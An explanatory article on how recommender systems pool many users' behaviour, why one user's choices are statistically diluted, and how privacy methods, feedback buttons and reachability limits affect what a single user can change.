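# How the combined choices of many users steer a recommender system, and why one user's choices barely register

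## How a recommender system learns from its users

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for each user of a service. Recommender systems produce the feeds on LinkedIn and X and the homepage on YouTube, and they choose the next track on streaming services. A recommender system chooses items automatically, using records of what people did with the items it showed them earlier. The company behind it keeps adjusting it so that more people watch, listen, click or buy.

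Users steer a large recommender through the patterns many of them share, and one person's choices barely affect what other people see. Suppose a hundred million people use a video service and one of them watches a cooking video to the end. Her homepage may fill with recipes that evening, but everyone else's recommendations will be almost exactly what they would have been if she had skipped the video, because one view is too small to tell apart from chance variation among so many users. If ten million people start finishing cooking videos in the same month, the recommendations change even for people who have never watched one.

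### From candidates to a ranked feed

When someone opens the app, the system has a fraction of a second to choose from a catalogue that may contain billions of items. Scoring them all would take too long, so a faster step called candidate generation first narrows the catalogue to a few hundred. For example, X's "For You" feed, whose code the company has made public, gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from the rest of the platform that seem to match the user's past activity (X, 2026).

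A slower and more accurate model then estimates what the user would do with each candidate. X's model produces fifteen probabilities per post, among them the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a mute and a report. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(reply) + … + w₁₅·P(report)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. After some corrections, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who already appears several times, the system sorts the candidate posts by score and shows the top ones.

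These predictions concern engagement, meaning the user's moment-to-moment actions, because companies can measure it for every item shown. Companies care about revenue and about people coming back next month, but they have no good way to measure what a single recommendation contributes to either. An essay on social media algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, explains this reasoning and reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Individuals are hard to predict, but the algorithms are accurate in the aggregate and good at finding posts that will appeal to a large crowd or a particular niche.

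The system logs what it shows each user and how the user responds, and these logs become the training data for the next version of the model. The logs are enormous; the Knight essay puts the number of behavioural records at TikTok on the order of a quadrillion. They include responses only to items that the system selected.

### Predicting one person from the others

Collaborative filtering means predicting what one user will like from the behaviour of users with similar records. The table gives an example with four invented users and four videos. A 1 means the user watched the video to the end, a 0 means they skipped it, and a question mark means the system has never shown it to them.

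| | Baking bread | Knife skills | Guitar lesson | Concert clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 |

To decide whether to show Dev the video on knife skills, the system compares Dev's record with other users' records on the videos they have both seen. Dev's record matches Ana's on all three such videos and Ben's on both, but differs from Chloe's on every one. Ana and Ben finished the knife video, so the system predicts that Dev will too, without needing any information about what the video contains.

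Comparing rows becomes unwieldy with millions of users. A method called matrix factorisation, which came to prominence in a public contest that Netflix opened in 2006, instead summarises each user and each item in a short list of numbers, called a vector. It predicts engagement by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The table needs only two numbers per vector. One comes to represent cooking and the other music, although nobody labels them. Dev's vector and the knife video's vector are both about (1, 0), so the predicted score is about 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. Dev's vector came from his own row, while the knife video's came entirely from the rows of Ana, Ben and Chloe, because Dev has never seen it.

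Today's large systems mostly use transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and feed them a user's history as a sequence of events. These systems still use the collaborative principle. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that Yandex built for its music service, in which tracks with similar listening patterns receive similar representations. When the engineers added this behavioural information to a representation that used only the sound of each track, the share of relevant tracks among the model's first ten predictions rose from 0.185 to 0.201. The older item-to-item form is also still in use, and *PI2I* (2026) presents a new version of it for the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. In its help pages, YouTube compares its system to word of mouth, automated on a massive scale.

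### What belongs to one user and what everyone shares

Dev's vector is part of the user state, which is what the system stores about one person, such as a viewing history or a user vector. The knife video's vector is part of the shared model, which consists of the learned parameters that the system uses for all users. These are the item vectors and, in a transformer, the network weights that turn any user's history into predictions.

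Yandex's system updates both the record of each listener's behavior and the model's weights. A real-time profile holds up to 1,000 events from the listener's last 72 hours, and the system joins it to an older record, giving the model up to 8,192 events. If a listener skips three ballads in a row, the input to her next recommendations changes very quickly, but the network's weights do not. All listeners share the same weights, and new ones reach the live service every ten minutes. According to *Sona Technical Report*, the median time between an event and a live model trained on it is 45 minutes. On Taobao, clicking a product triggers a computation that stores new candidates for that shopper within 200 milliseconds.

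The shared model can also update quickly. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a design that carries updated embeddings (the learned vectors) from training to the live service in about 20 seconds, while in *CS3* (2026) the cycle from display to updated parameters often takes about half an hour. One person can greatly change her own user state in an evening of unusual viewing, but the shared model learns from that evening together with everyone else's viewing. YouTube lets people delete the watch history on which their homepage mainly relies, but no user has a comparable control over the shared model.

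Whether data counts as user state depends more on how it is used than on where it is stored. Some systems keep a learned vector for each user on the same servers as the item vectors and train both in the same run. The user's vector is still user state, because it describes one person and the system uses it to make predictions for that person.

### How training adjusts the shared model

The optimiser is the process that adjusts the system to score better on its objective. It works at two levels, and the lower one is the training algorithm. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. Rendle (2021), in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*, gives a common form, here without the extra term that keeps the parameters from growing too large:

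L(θ) = Σ over users u, Σ over items i, of α(u,i) · ℓ(ŷ(u,i), y(u,i))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ŷ for the predicted engagement and y for what the user did (1 or 0). The function ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared difference, and α sets how much each case counts. The sum runs over all users, and each user's record appears only in her own few terms.

Gradient descent lowers this sum through many small steps. For each example, or each small batch of examples, it works out in which direction a slight change in the parameters would reduce the error, and moves them a little that way:

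θ ← θ − η · (slope of ℓ with respect to θ)

The learning rate η keeps the steps small. In the simplest case, a single number h describes the cooking video, every viewer's number is 1 and the penalty is the squared error. If h is 0.60 and η is 0.01, the system predicts 0.60 for our viewer. She watches to the end, and the step raises h by 2 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.008, to 0.608. The next viewer skips the video, and h drops to about 0.596. While 60% of such viewers finish the video, h stays around 0.60. It climbs towards 0.70 only when the share who finish rises to 70%.

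Rendle points out that in models of this kind, a training step usually changes only the embeddings involved in that example, so our viewer's evening leaves most of the catalogue's embeddings unchanged. But the cooking video has a single vector that is used for all users, so her small change to it affects the predictions for everyone who might see the video next. In a transformer, every prediction also uses the shared network weights, so examples from all users change the same weights.

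Some users influence the system more than others. Someone who spends four hours a day on a service generates far more examples than someone who visits only on Sundays. Designers can use α to reduce the weight of the heaviest users, an option Rendle mentions.

### How companies choose between versions

Gradient descent tunes a model's parameters, but people choose the model's design, including how long a user history it takes in. In many systems, people also choose the weights in the ranking formula. Companies make these choices using A/B tests, which are an upper level of optimisation above gradient descent. In an A/B test, a company gives one version of the system to randomly chosen users and another to the rest, then compares the two groups' averages.

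The Yandex engineers used an A/B test to decide how much a predicted "like" should count when the system orders tracks. They tested three settings, each on 5% of users. With no separate weight on likes, total listening time rose by 2.05% over the existing system, and the number of likes did not change significantly. A moderate weight raised listening time by 2.45% and likes by 6.56%. Doubling that weight raised listening time by 2.28% and likes by 11.93%. The engineers kept a weight above zero. They could not have learned this weight through training, because the combined score that orders the tracks is not part of the training loss.

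Engineers judge changes to a recommender mainly by averages over very large groups, and the differences can be tiny. In *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), YouTube's engineers report that a new way of representing videos raised engagement across the site by 0.09% (interval 0.06% to 0.11%), which they treat as a substantial gain. No viewer could notice such a change in her own viewing. An average can also hide who benefits. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that a new model raised time spent by 2.10% overall, with a rise of 2.38% among daily users, 0.82% among monthly users and no significant change among new members. The model now serves most of the feed's traffic.

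Netflix describes its experiments as asking its members which experience resonates with them. This description is fair, but the result is an average across members, and the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the two groups do not influence each other through the model they share.

### The feedback loop

Recommendations influence what people choose, the choices become training data, and the retrained system makes the next recommendations. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, write this loop as a set of linked equations. Without the terms for random disturbance, and in simplified notation, they amount to:

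- next state of user i = fᵢ(present state of user i, what the recommender showed)
- next state of the recommender = F(its present state, the actions of users 1, 2, …, n)

"State of user i" here means the person's own tastes or habits, not the system's record of them. Each user has a separate equation, and the recommender has a single equation that includes the actions of all n users.

The recommender's state in the second equation includes both the stored user states and the shared model, and a user's action can affect later recommendations through either. When our viewer finishes the cooking video, her stored history changes, which changes her next page. The shared model computes the predictions for that page but does not itself change. More slowly, her action also enters the pooled logs, which are used to update the shared model by gradient descent, and the updated model affects everyone's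 recommendations. A/B tests add a slower feedback loop, because the version that wins on average produces the next round of logs. *TGR* (2026) describes this loop at Tencent, where the company fully introduced a new source of candidates after it did well in a test. The items it exposed, along with users' responses to them, gradually entered the training data.

As Dean and colleagues note, a recommender that keeps revising its estimates based on users' responses is part of a feedback loop even if users' tastes stay the same.

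Engineers know this feedback loop well and try to manage it. The Yandex system discards traffic served by experimental models to keep their output out of the training data. But it was still trained on data shaped by its predecessor. It learned which tracks are similar from between 220 and 240 million pairs that the existing recommender had served together over three weeks, so its measure of similarity partly depends on which tracks that recommender grouped.

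### A current system compared

LinkedIn, which has 1.2 billion members, follows the sequence closely in its feed. The system collects candidate posts from several sources. A single transformer takes in up to 1,000 posts the member has seen, along with the member's reactions, and typically scores 512 candidates in one pass. A weighted formula combines the predicted actions into a ranking, and business rules make the final changes. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily on new interactions.

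LinkedIn adds to its stored member histories daily, so a new like may not appear there within minutes, whereas at Yandex it would. LinkedIn's model also depends on counts of each post's popularity, which Hertel and colleagues found it could not infer from a member's own history. These counts are not learned parameters, but they are another way that many people's behaviour affects each person's recommendations.

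Yandex's design departs further from the standard sequence by replacing more than fifteen candidate generators, and the ranking models that followed them, with a single model. In a seven-day test with 15% of users in each group, the model raised the number of active users by 4.53%, though the company had not yet extended it to all traffic when it published the results. The model still proposes candidates and then ranks them, but both steps use the same encoding of the listener's history. As a result, more of what each listener hears depends on a single set of parameters trained on the behaviour of all listeners.

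## In what sense one user is noise

Every listener contributes to those shared parameters, but one listener's contribution is so small that engineers can usually treat it as noise, meaning variation that the optimiser cannot tell apart from chance and that largely cancels in an average over many users. The claim has three versions:

- One user's effect on the shared model is small. If she had behaved differently, the model would make nearly the same predictions for everyone else.
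- Her effect is undetectable. Nobody who examined the model or its recommendations could tell whether her data had gone into it.
- She cannot direct her effect. She has no way of choosing her behaviour so that the model moves towards an outcome she wants.

One user's choices can be noise in one sense but not in another. Someone who knows where to look may detect their effect even if it is small, and a large effect is of no use to the user who causes it if she cannot predict its direction.

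People who work on large systems usually mean the first version. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Brennan, Lin and colleagues, who work at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, call it "improbable" that each user's actions meaningfully affect what a global recommender shows to every other user. They expect a user's influence to reach mainly people with similar tastes. They start from this assumption in their model of experiments and do not measure it.

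None of the three versions means that one user's effect is zero. If changing one user's data never altered the model, then changing the data of all hundred million users, one after another, would not alter it either, and the system would learn nothing from its users.

### One click among a hundred million

Suppose 100 million users each see a video, and each clicks on it with probability one half, independently of the others. The service records the fraction of users who click, which will be close to 0.5. If one user clicks when she would otherwise have scrolled past, that fraction rises by 0.00000001.

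The average also varies by chance. A single yes-or-no choice at even odds has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of N independent choices like it has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, called the standard error. Here the standard error is 0.00005, about 5,000 times the effect of the one click.

As the number of users, N, grows, one user's effect shrinks as 1/N but the standard error shrinks only as 1/√N, so a single user is harder to detect in a larger service.

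| Users | Effect of one changed click | Standard error | Changed clicks that match one standard error | As a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 500 | 0.05% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.00005 | 5,000 | 0.005% |

About √N/2 people acting together, or 5,000 in the largest case, can therefore move the average by as much as chance typically does, assuming none of them would otherwise have clicked. If they would have clicked half the time anyway, 10,000 people have to commit to clicking. Analysts usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, which doubles these numbers, but even 20,000 people are 0.02% of the users.

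A ranking can turn a tiny difference into a visible one. Suppose the service promotes the video to everyone if at least half of the 100 million users click. The count will nearly always finish hundreds or thousands of clicks away from that threshold, so one more click will change nothing. But there is a chance of about 1 in 12,500 that one user's click will determine whether the service promotes the video to everyone, though she cannot know this beforehand. The chance is far smaller if the threshold is well away from the expected click rate.

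### Why shared leanings do not cancel

The standard error of 0.00005 depends on people choosing independently, and they don't. They have the same holidays, follow the same news and hear about the same new series in the same week. The correlation ρ measures how far two people's choices tend to vary together: it is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If every choice has variance σ² and every pair of users has correlation ρ, then

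variance of the average = σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ²

This comes from adding up the covariances over all ordered pairs of users, including each user paired with herself, and dividing by N². The N pairs of a user with herself contribute σ² each, and the other N(N − 1) pairs contribute ρσ² each.

With 100 million users, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 0.00000001 and the second is almost exactly 0.01. The standard deviation of the average is therefore about 0.1. If the users chose independently, it would be 0.0001, a thousand times smaller. Yet at a correlation of 0.01, one person's choice is practically useless for predicting another's.

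Adding users reduces only the first term. The second stays near ρσ² no matter how many users there are, so an average over 100 million people with this correlation varies about as much as an average over 100 independent people. The two terms are equal when ρ is about 1/N, so for 100 million people, a correlation of one in 100 million is enough to double the variance compared with independent users.

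We can think of each choice as partly a response to something shared, such as a cold weekend, and partly a private matter, such as whether the phone rang. Averaging over many users cancels the private influences, so the shared ones dominate the data that reach the optimiser. For clicks at even odds, where σ is 0.5, a correlation of 0.01 between users makes the overall click rate vary by about five percentage points, which is five million times the effect of one changed click. This correlation also lowers the chance that a single click decides whether the video reaches everyone, from 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 12.5 million.

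The formula simplifies in two ways. First, it covers only the parts of users' choices that vary together. A lasting common taste, such as the steady 60% of viewers who finish the cooking video, is part of the average. Second, it gives every pair of users the same correlation, whereas real users' choices correlate more strongly with those of similar people. If cooking fans watch more this month and music fans watch less, the overall average may not change, but a model with separate numbers for cooking and music will reflect both changes.

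If users mostly repeat patterns that others also supply, a recommender should work nearly as well without many of them. *Uncovering the information core in recommender systems* (2014) reports that a core of about 20% of users was enough to reach 90% of the accuracy achieved with the full data. The researchers selected these users for their usefulness, so a random fifth might do worse, and they worked with older forms of collaborative filtering.

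### One user's share of a training step

Dilution also happens inside the training algorithm, which usually averages the gradients (the slopes in the earlier formula) over a batch of B examples before each step:

θ ← θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)/B

In the earlier example, a viewer who finished the cooking video raised the video's number h from 0.60 to 0.608, because the system took a step for her alone. In a batch with 4,999 other viewers of the same video, she contributes 0.0000016 to the step. If she had skipped the video, the step would differ by 0.000004. The chance mix of finishers and skippers in a batch of 5,000 moves h by about 0.00014, which is 35 times the difference her choice makes.

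Later training shrinks what is left of the difference she made to h, though never quite to zero. With one viewer at a time and a learning rate of 0.01, each new viewer reduces it by 2%. About 13% of it remains after 100 more viewers, and less than 0.005% after 500.

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, write the average gradient for a population in which a share α behaves differently from the rest:

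g = (1 − α)g₀ + αg*

Here g₀ is the average gradient of everyone else, and g* is the average gradient of the share α. To cancel everyone else's effect on the model, g* would have to be (1 − α)/α times as large as g₀ and point the opposite way. For one typical user among 100 million, that factor is 99,999,999. Finishing or skipping a video doesn't produce a gradient anywhere near that large, so her viewing alone cannot turn the model against the common pattern.

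One user's choices are diluted less when hardly anyone else has watched the same item, or when she supplies far more examples than most users. *Power of the Few* (2019) studied two older collaborative filtering methods on three datasets and found that the reach of influential users also depends heavily on the algorithm and its settings.

### Deleting data and training again

The arithmetic so far describes averages and a model with a single parameter. A neural network has millions of parameters that affect one another during training, so a tiny change can spread. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) measured this by training a recommender, deleting one randomly chosen interaction by one user, and retraining it from the same starting weights with the same random seed. Without the deletion, the two models would have been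 identical.

They then compared the ranked lists that the two models produced, using rank-biased overlap, a score that gives most weight to the top of the list. Identical lists score 1, and two randomly shuffled lists score about 0.5. On a dataset of 192,602 check-ins by 2,106 users of Foursquare, a service for recording visits to places, the average score was between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the model. One missing check-in had reordered the lists for people with no connection to the user who made it.

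The new lists were about as good as the old ones, with a change of less than 0.001 in a standard measure of how highly the model ranks the item that the user actually chooses next. According to Oh and colleagues, the order changes because the deletion slightly alters one update, which alters the starting point for the next, and the differences build up over many passes through the data. They add that training rewards the model only for placing the next choice high in the list, so small differences in the parameters can rearrange the other items. The timing of the deleted interaction also mattered. In the most stable of the four models, the overlap was 0.86 after deleting a user's first interaction and 0.96 after deleting a user's last.

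These results count against the first version of the claim, at least for small datasets and exact rankings. One user had a negligible effect on the accuracy of the predictions but a real effect on which items other people would see. The results count much less against the third version, because she could not have foreseen how the lists would change. Oh and colleagues also built a method, CASPER, that searches the training data for the interaction whose removal would most disturb later updates. Deleting that interaction lowered the overlap for the most stable model from 0.93 to 0.67. Someone with access to the data could use CASPER to make recommendations erratic, but not to choose which items rise.

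Networks outside recommendation behave similarly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly altered one of two copies of the same image or language network, then trained both under identical conditions. Changing as little as a single weight early in training reliably led the two copies to different solutions, while the same change made later did not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although more pre-training made some language models less stable.

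Large recommenders probably resemble the stable networks more than the fragile ones, because many of them keep updating a trained model instead of starting afresh. They also have far more data than Oh and colleagues used, whose datasets had at most 4,675 users. But a real service cannot fix every source of randomness, such as the order in which examples arrive. Two production runs on the same data could therefore produce different rankings, and nobody could attribute a particular reordering to one user.

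Designers can reduce the sensitivity. *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024) further trains an existing recommender while randomly altering a small share of the interactions, for example 0.1%, in each pass. It penalises the model whenever its lists depart from the original ones. On three datasets, this made the rankings considerably more stable without reducing the accuracy of the predictions.

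Removing whole users has a more predictable effect on the items they liked. *TRU* (2026) measured this effect in a study of unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The researchers deleted a group of users from a dataset of Amazon clothing purchases, retrained two models from scratch, and counted how often the items linked to those users appeared in the top 20 recommendations. The count fell by 12.4% in one model (from 6,604 to 5,784) and by 18.3% in the other (from 7,404 to 6,048). For most of these items, the deleted users accounted for less than 10% of the interactions, and the remaining customers kept the items in the rankings. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) warns that a model may even relearn the deleted data from associated records. Removing just one user from the group would normally have a far smaller effect than removing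 all of them.

### Tests aimed at one user

A company that watches its average click rate will never notice one user, but other tests are more sensitive. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data by computing a statistic from the model's output and comparing it with a threshold.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that can sometimes tell whether a user's data was used to train a recommender. Some look for a user's whole history and others for a single interaction, which is harder to separate from everything else the same person did. An attacker who can see only ranked lists may check how closely a user's recommendations resemble her past choices. This test may partly detect the system's response to her own history, so a successful attack doesn't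 necessarily mean that she changed anyone else's recommendations.

Shared tastes make these attacks less reliable. Two people with similar histories may receive similar recommendations even if the model was trained on only one person's data, and popular items appear in the lists of both members and non-members. He and colleagues therefore put particular weight on how well an attack performs at a low false-positive rate, when it rarely misclassifies a non-member as a member.

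Whether a user is detectable also depends on what the observer already knows. In the example of 100 million clicks, the chance variation that hides one user comes from other people's choices. An observer who knew all of those choices and the exact average could calculate hers.

### A deliberate limit on one record's influence

Differential privacy closes this gap by adding randomness that the observer cannot subtract. It applies to a randomised procedure A, such as a training algorithm with added noise, which turns a dataset into an output. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the standard definition. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

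P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits the factor by which one record can raise the probability of any outcome. That limit is e^ε, or about 1.11 when ε = 0.1. Deep learning researchers commonly accept values of ε up to 10, where the limit is about 22,000 and the formal guarantee is weak. The parameter δ allows a small departure from this limit, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of training records. If both parameters were zero, the output could not depend on the data at all.

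The usual method adds clipping and noise to the training step. The algorithm first clips the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a chosen length C to length C. It then adds up the gradients in the batch, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size B. Because of clipping, one record can contribute at most C/B to the average, however unusual it is, and the noise masks a contribution of that size. Ordinary averaging also divides by B, but it doesn't limit the length of a gradient or add noise.

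The protection weakens each time the algorithm passes over the same records. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate ε for a million examples, batches of 5,000, noise with a standard deviation equal to C, and a δ of one in a million. They get 0.59 after one pass and 4.62 after a hundred, which correspond to factors of about 1.8 and 101. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate. Solanki and colleagues show that clipping and noise weaken the influence of coordinated groups as well as individuals.

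Engineers can add the randomness to a recommender's training data, its training steps or its finished lists, according to *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025). The paper also describes a shortcut for models with many embeddings, which adds noise only to the parameters that a training step changes. With this shortcut, the privacy guarantee holds only against someone who sees nothing but the final model.

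### Protecting a record and protecting a person

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. Differential privacy limits what the output can reveal about a single event if a record is one click or one play, and about a person if a record is everything that person has done. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) calls these event-level and user-level privacy, and the difference is large for anyone who uses a service every day.

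Suppose a listener has 300 plays in the data and each play is protected with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Because the factors multiply, the guarantee for all 300 together is only ε = 30. The limit is then e³⁰, or about ten trillion, which is so loose that she has practically no guarantee. Her plays are also likely to resemble one another. If she listens to Finnish tango every night, hiding one evening leaves hundreds of others that show the same habit. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives this dependence among one user's examples as a reason to protect the whole user.

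The training algorithm calculates how all of one user's data, or a sample of it, would change the model. It clips that change to at most length C, averages it with the changes from other users and adds noise. A listener with 8,000 plays therefore has the same maximum influence on a training step as one with eight.

Even "everything one person has done" can be ambiguous. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) discusses a collection of emails, where a message may belong to its sender alone or to several people. A video service has a similar problem when a family shares one account. The paper recommends protecting whole users, or larger units, whenever possible.

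User-level protection limits what the model reveals about a person's own data, but the model can still learn about them from similar people's data. A model trained without Dev's row in the earlier table could still recommend the knife video to him after he finished the bread-baking video, because Ana's and Ben's rows contain the same pattern.

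## What a single user can still change

Dev's own choices still largely determine what he sees, because the shared model bases his recommendations on his history. A user can also affect other people's recommendations when she watches an item few others have watched, or when she is far more active than most users.

### Training one's own feed

Many people shape their feeds on purpose. To measure this, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) and recruited 750 people to use it, 657 of whom they included in the analysis. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the researchers would learn what people in general like. Everyone listened for five minutes as they would on Spotify, then for another five. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the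 algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing new. The player chose songs at random for every group, so differences in behaviour came from what people believed about the algorithm.

The group that heard about likes pressed "like" or "dislike" on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for the group that heard about listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information. One participant who wanted to hear more punk gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated.

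Some of this could be obedience, since telling people that likes matter may prompt them to press the button. But the instructions for the group told about listening time never mentioned likes, and that group still rated 3.0 fewer songs than the group told nothing new. In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar on real services. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied widely over ten runs. The experiment also doesn't show whether such efforts improve anyone's recommendations.

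*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a game to model what users give up when they steer an algorithm. The algorithm maximises engagement and offers two kinds of item. Everyone spends longer on the tempting kind, but some users get more out of the other kind. They can decide whether to start a tempting item, but once they start, impulse determines how long they continue. Refusing it gives the algorithm evidence of what they want, but they lose whatever enjoyment the item would have given them.

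The outcome depends partly on other users. Shirali treats everyone with the same interests as a single player. If that group is large enough, its readiness to refuse tempting items leads the algorithm to open with the rewarding kind, so its members lose nothing. If the group is too small, refusing is worthwhile only when

1/(1 − γ) > r_b/(r_b − r_a)

Here r_a is the value to the user of a tempting item, r_b the value of a rewarding one, and γ how much she cares about the next recommendation relative to the present one. The left side is roughly the number of recommendations she looks ahead. If a rewarding item is worth 1 to her and a tempting one 0.8, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead to turn down the tempting items. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts them and keeps getting them.

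A button that takes a little effort to press makes steering easier, because the user can signal her dislike without refusing every tempting item. If people spend twice as long on tempting items and the effort of pressing the button is set at 0.1, the threshold in the example falls from 5 to 3.5. The model assumes that the algorithm has information about how each group behaves, which is more than a real system has.

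Steering can also affect the company's data. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) studies a related game and finds that strategic users can help the company at first by giving it cues it would otherwise miss. But these users are responding to one particular algorithm, so their data can mislead the company when it tries another.

### Buttons that say no

TikTok's "Not Interested" button takes some effort to use, since users have to open the share menu or press and hold a video to find it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the button with software-controlled accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They trained an account on cooking videos and copied its viewing history to several new accounts. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts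 that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the share on an untrained account.

These effects could wear off. In further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted this as a relapse if the account then received significantly more videos on the topic than an account that kept rejecting it.

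| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Each account had only one interest and rejected it more persistently than most people would, so Kaplan and colleagues do not expect real users to see the same percentages.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had each of their accounts watch 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic in August 2022, then tested ways to remove that topic from its recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested", YouTube's equivalent button, reduced the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average, and deleting videos from the watch history reduced it by 77%. Neither method had a significant effect on the recommendations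 beside a playing video.

Few people use such controls. About 44% of the American adults whom Liu and colleagues surveyed did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Most of the platforms that contributed to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reported that no more than a few percent of users actively use ranking controls other than following accounts.

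Pressing a button also gives little information about what the user dislikes, which could be the topic, the creator or the tone. Companies have begun to accept requests in plain language instead. Meta announced such a feature for Facebook in October 2026. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that the company combines these requests with its existing signals, so it matters what happens when a request conflicts with the user's later behaviour.

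Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe how a system built at Meta handles this. It first removes any candidate that fits the user's stated wishes too poorly, then ranks the rest by

score = α · (match with the request) + (1 − α) · (predicted engagement)

Suppose α is 0.5. A post that matches the request at 0.9 but has a predicted engagement of 0.2 scores 0.55. A post that matches at only 0.3 but has a predicted engagement of 0.9 scores 0.60, so it ranks higher. The user can exclude what she clearly rejects, but predictions learned from everyone still influence the order of what remains. Xu and colleagues also feed what the system learns from requests back into the main ranking model, so a request can become a small part of the training data.

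### Items that no change of behaviour can reach

Other people's behaviour largely determines the vectors that represent items, so a user may be unable to get some items recommended to her, however she changes her own ratings. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, call an item reachable for a user if some permitted change to her ratings would make the system recommend it. They hold the item vectors fixed while her vector changes, which is reasonable if one person's ratings barely affect the item vectors.

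In the two-number model from earlier, where one number represents cooking and the other music, take four videos:

- baking bread, (1, 0)
- a concert clip, (0, 1)
- a chess lesson, (0, 0)
- a singing chef, (0.4, 0.4)

The system recommends the video with the highest score. A user's ratings determine her vector, which might be any of these:

| User's vector | Baking bread | Concert clip | Chess lesson | Singing chef |
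|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), likes cooking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1), likes music | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1), likes both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (−1, −1), dislikes both | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

The singing chef never comes first, whatever the user's vector, even for someone who loves both cooking and music. The chef's vector equals 0.4 times the bread vector plus 0.4 times the concert vector plus 0.2 times the chess vector. Because these weights add up to 1, his score is always a weighted average of the other three scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

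The chef's video lies inside the triangle formed by the other three videos. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. If the system recommends one item at a time, only items at the corners of the hull can come first. The hull includes only items the user has not yet seen. Once she has watched the bread video, the chef's video can come first for her, but a real catalogue has thousands of other cooking videos that the system could recommend before it.

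The user also needs enough ratings to move her vector freely. If each vector has two numbers, she must be able to change her ratings of two videos whose vectors point in different directions, such as the bread video and the concert clip. If each vector has 100 numbers, she needs 100 suitably varied ratings to be sure of reaching everything that is reachable.

Dean, Rich and Recht audited models trained on MovieLens, a set of about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 numbers per vector, only about 60% of the films passed their reachability test for people who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. The test can miss some reachable films, so these shares are lower bounds. Larger vectors mainly helped people with long histories. When users could only react to five new films, they could reach more films with the smaller models.

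Many systems add some randomness to their recommendations, so an item can be more or less reachable. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) measures how high a user could raise her probability of seeing an item by changing her ratings.

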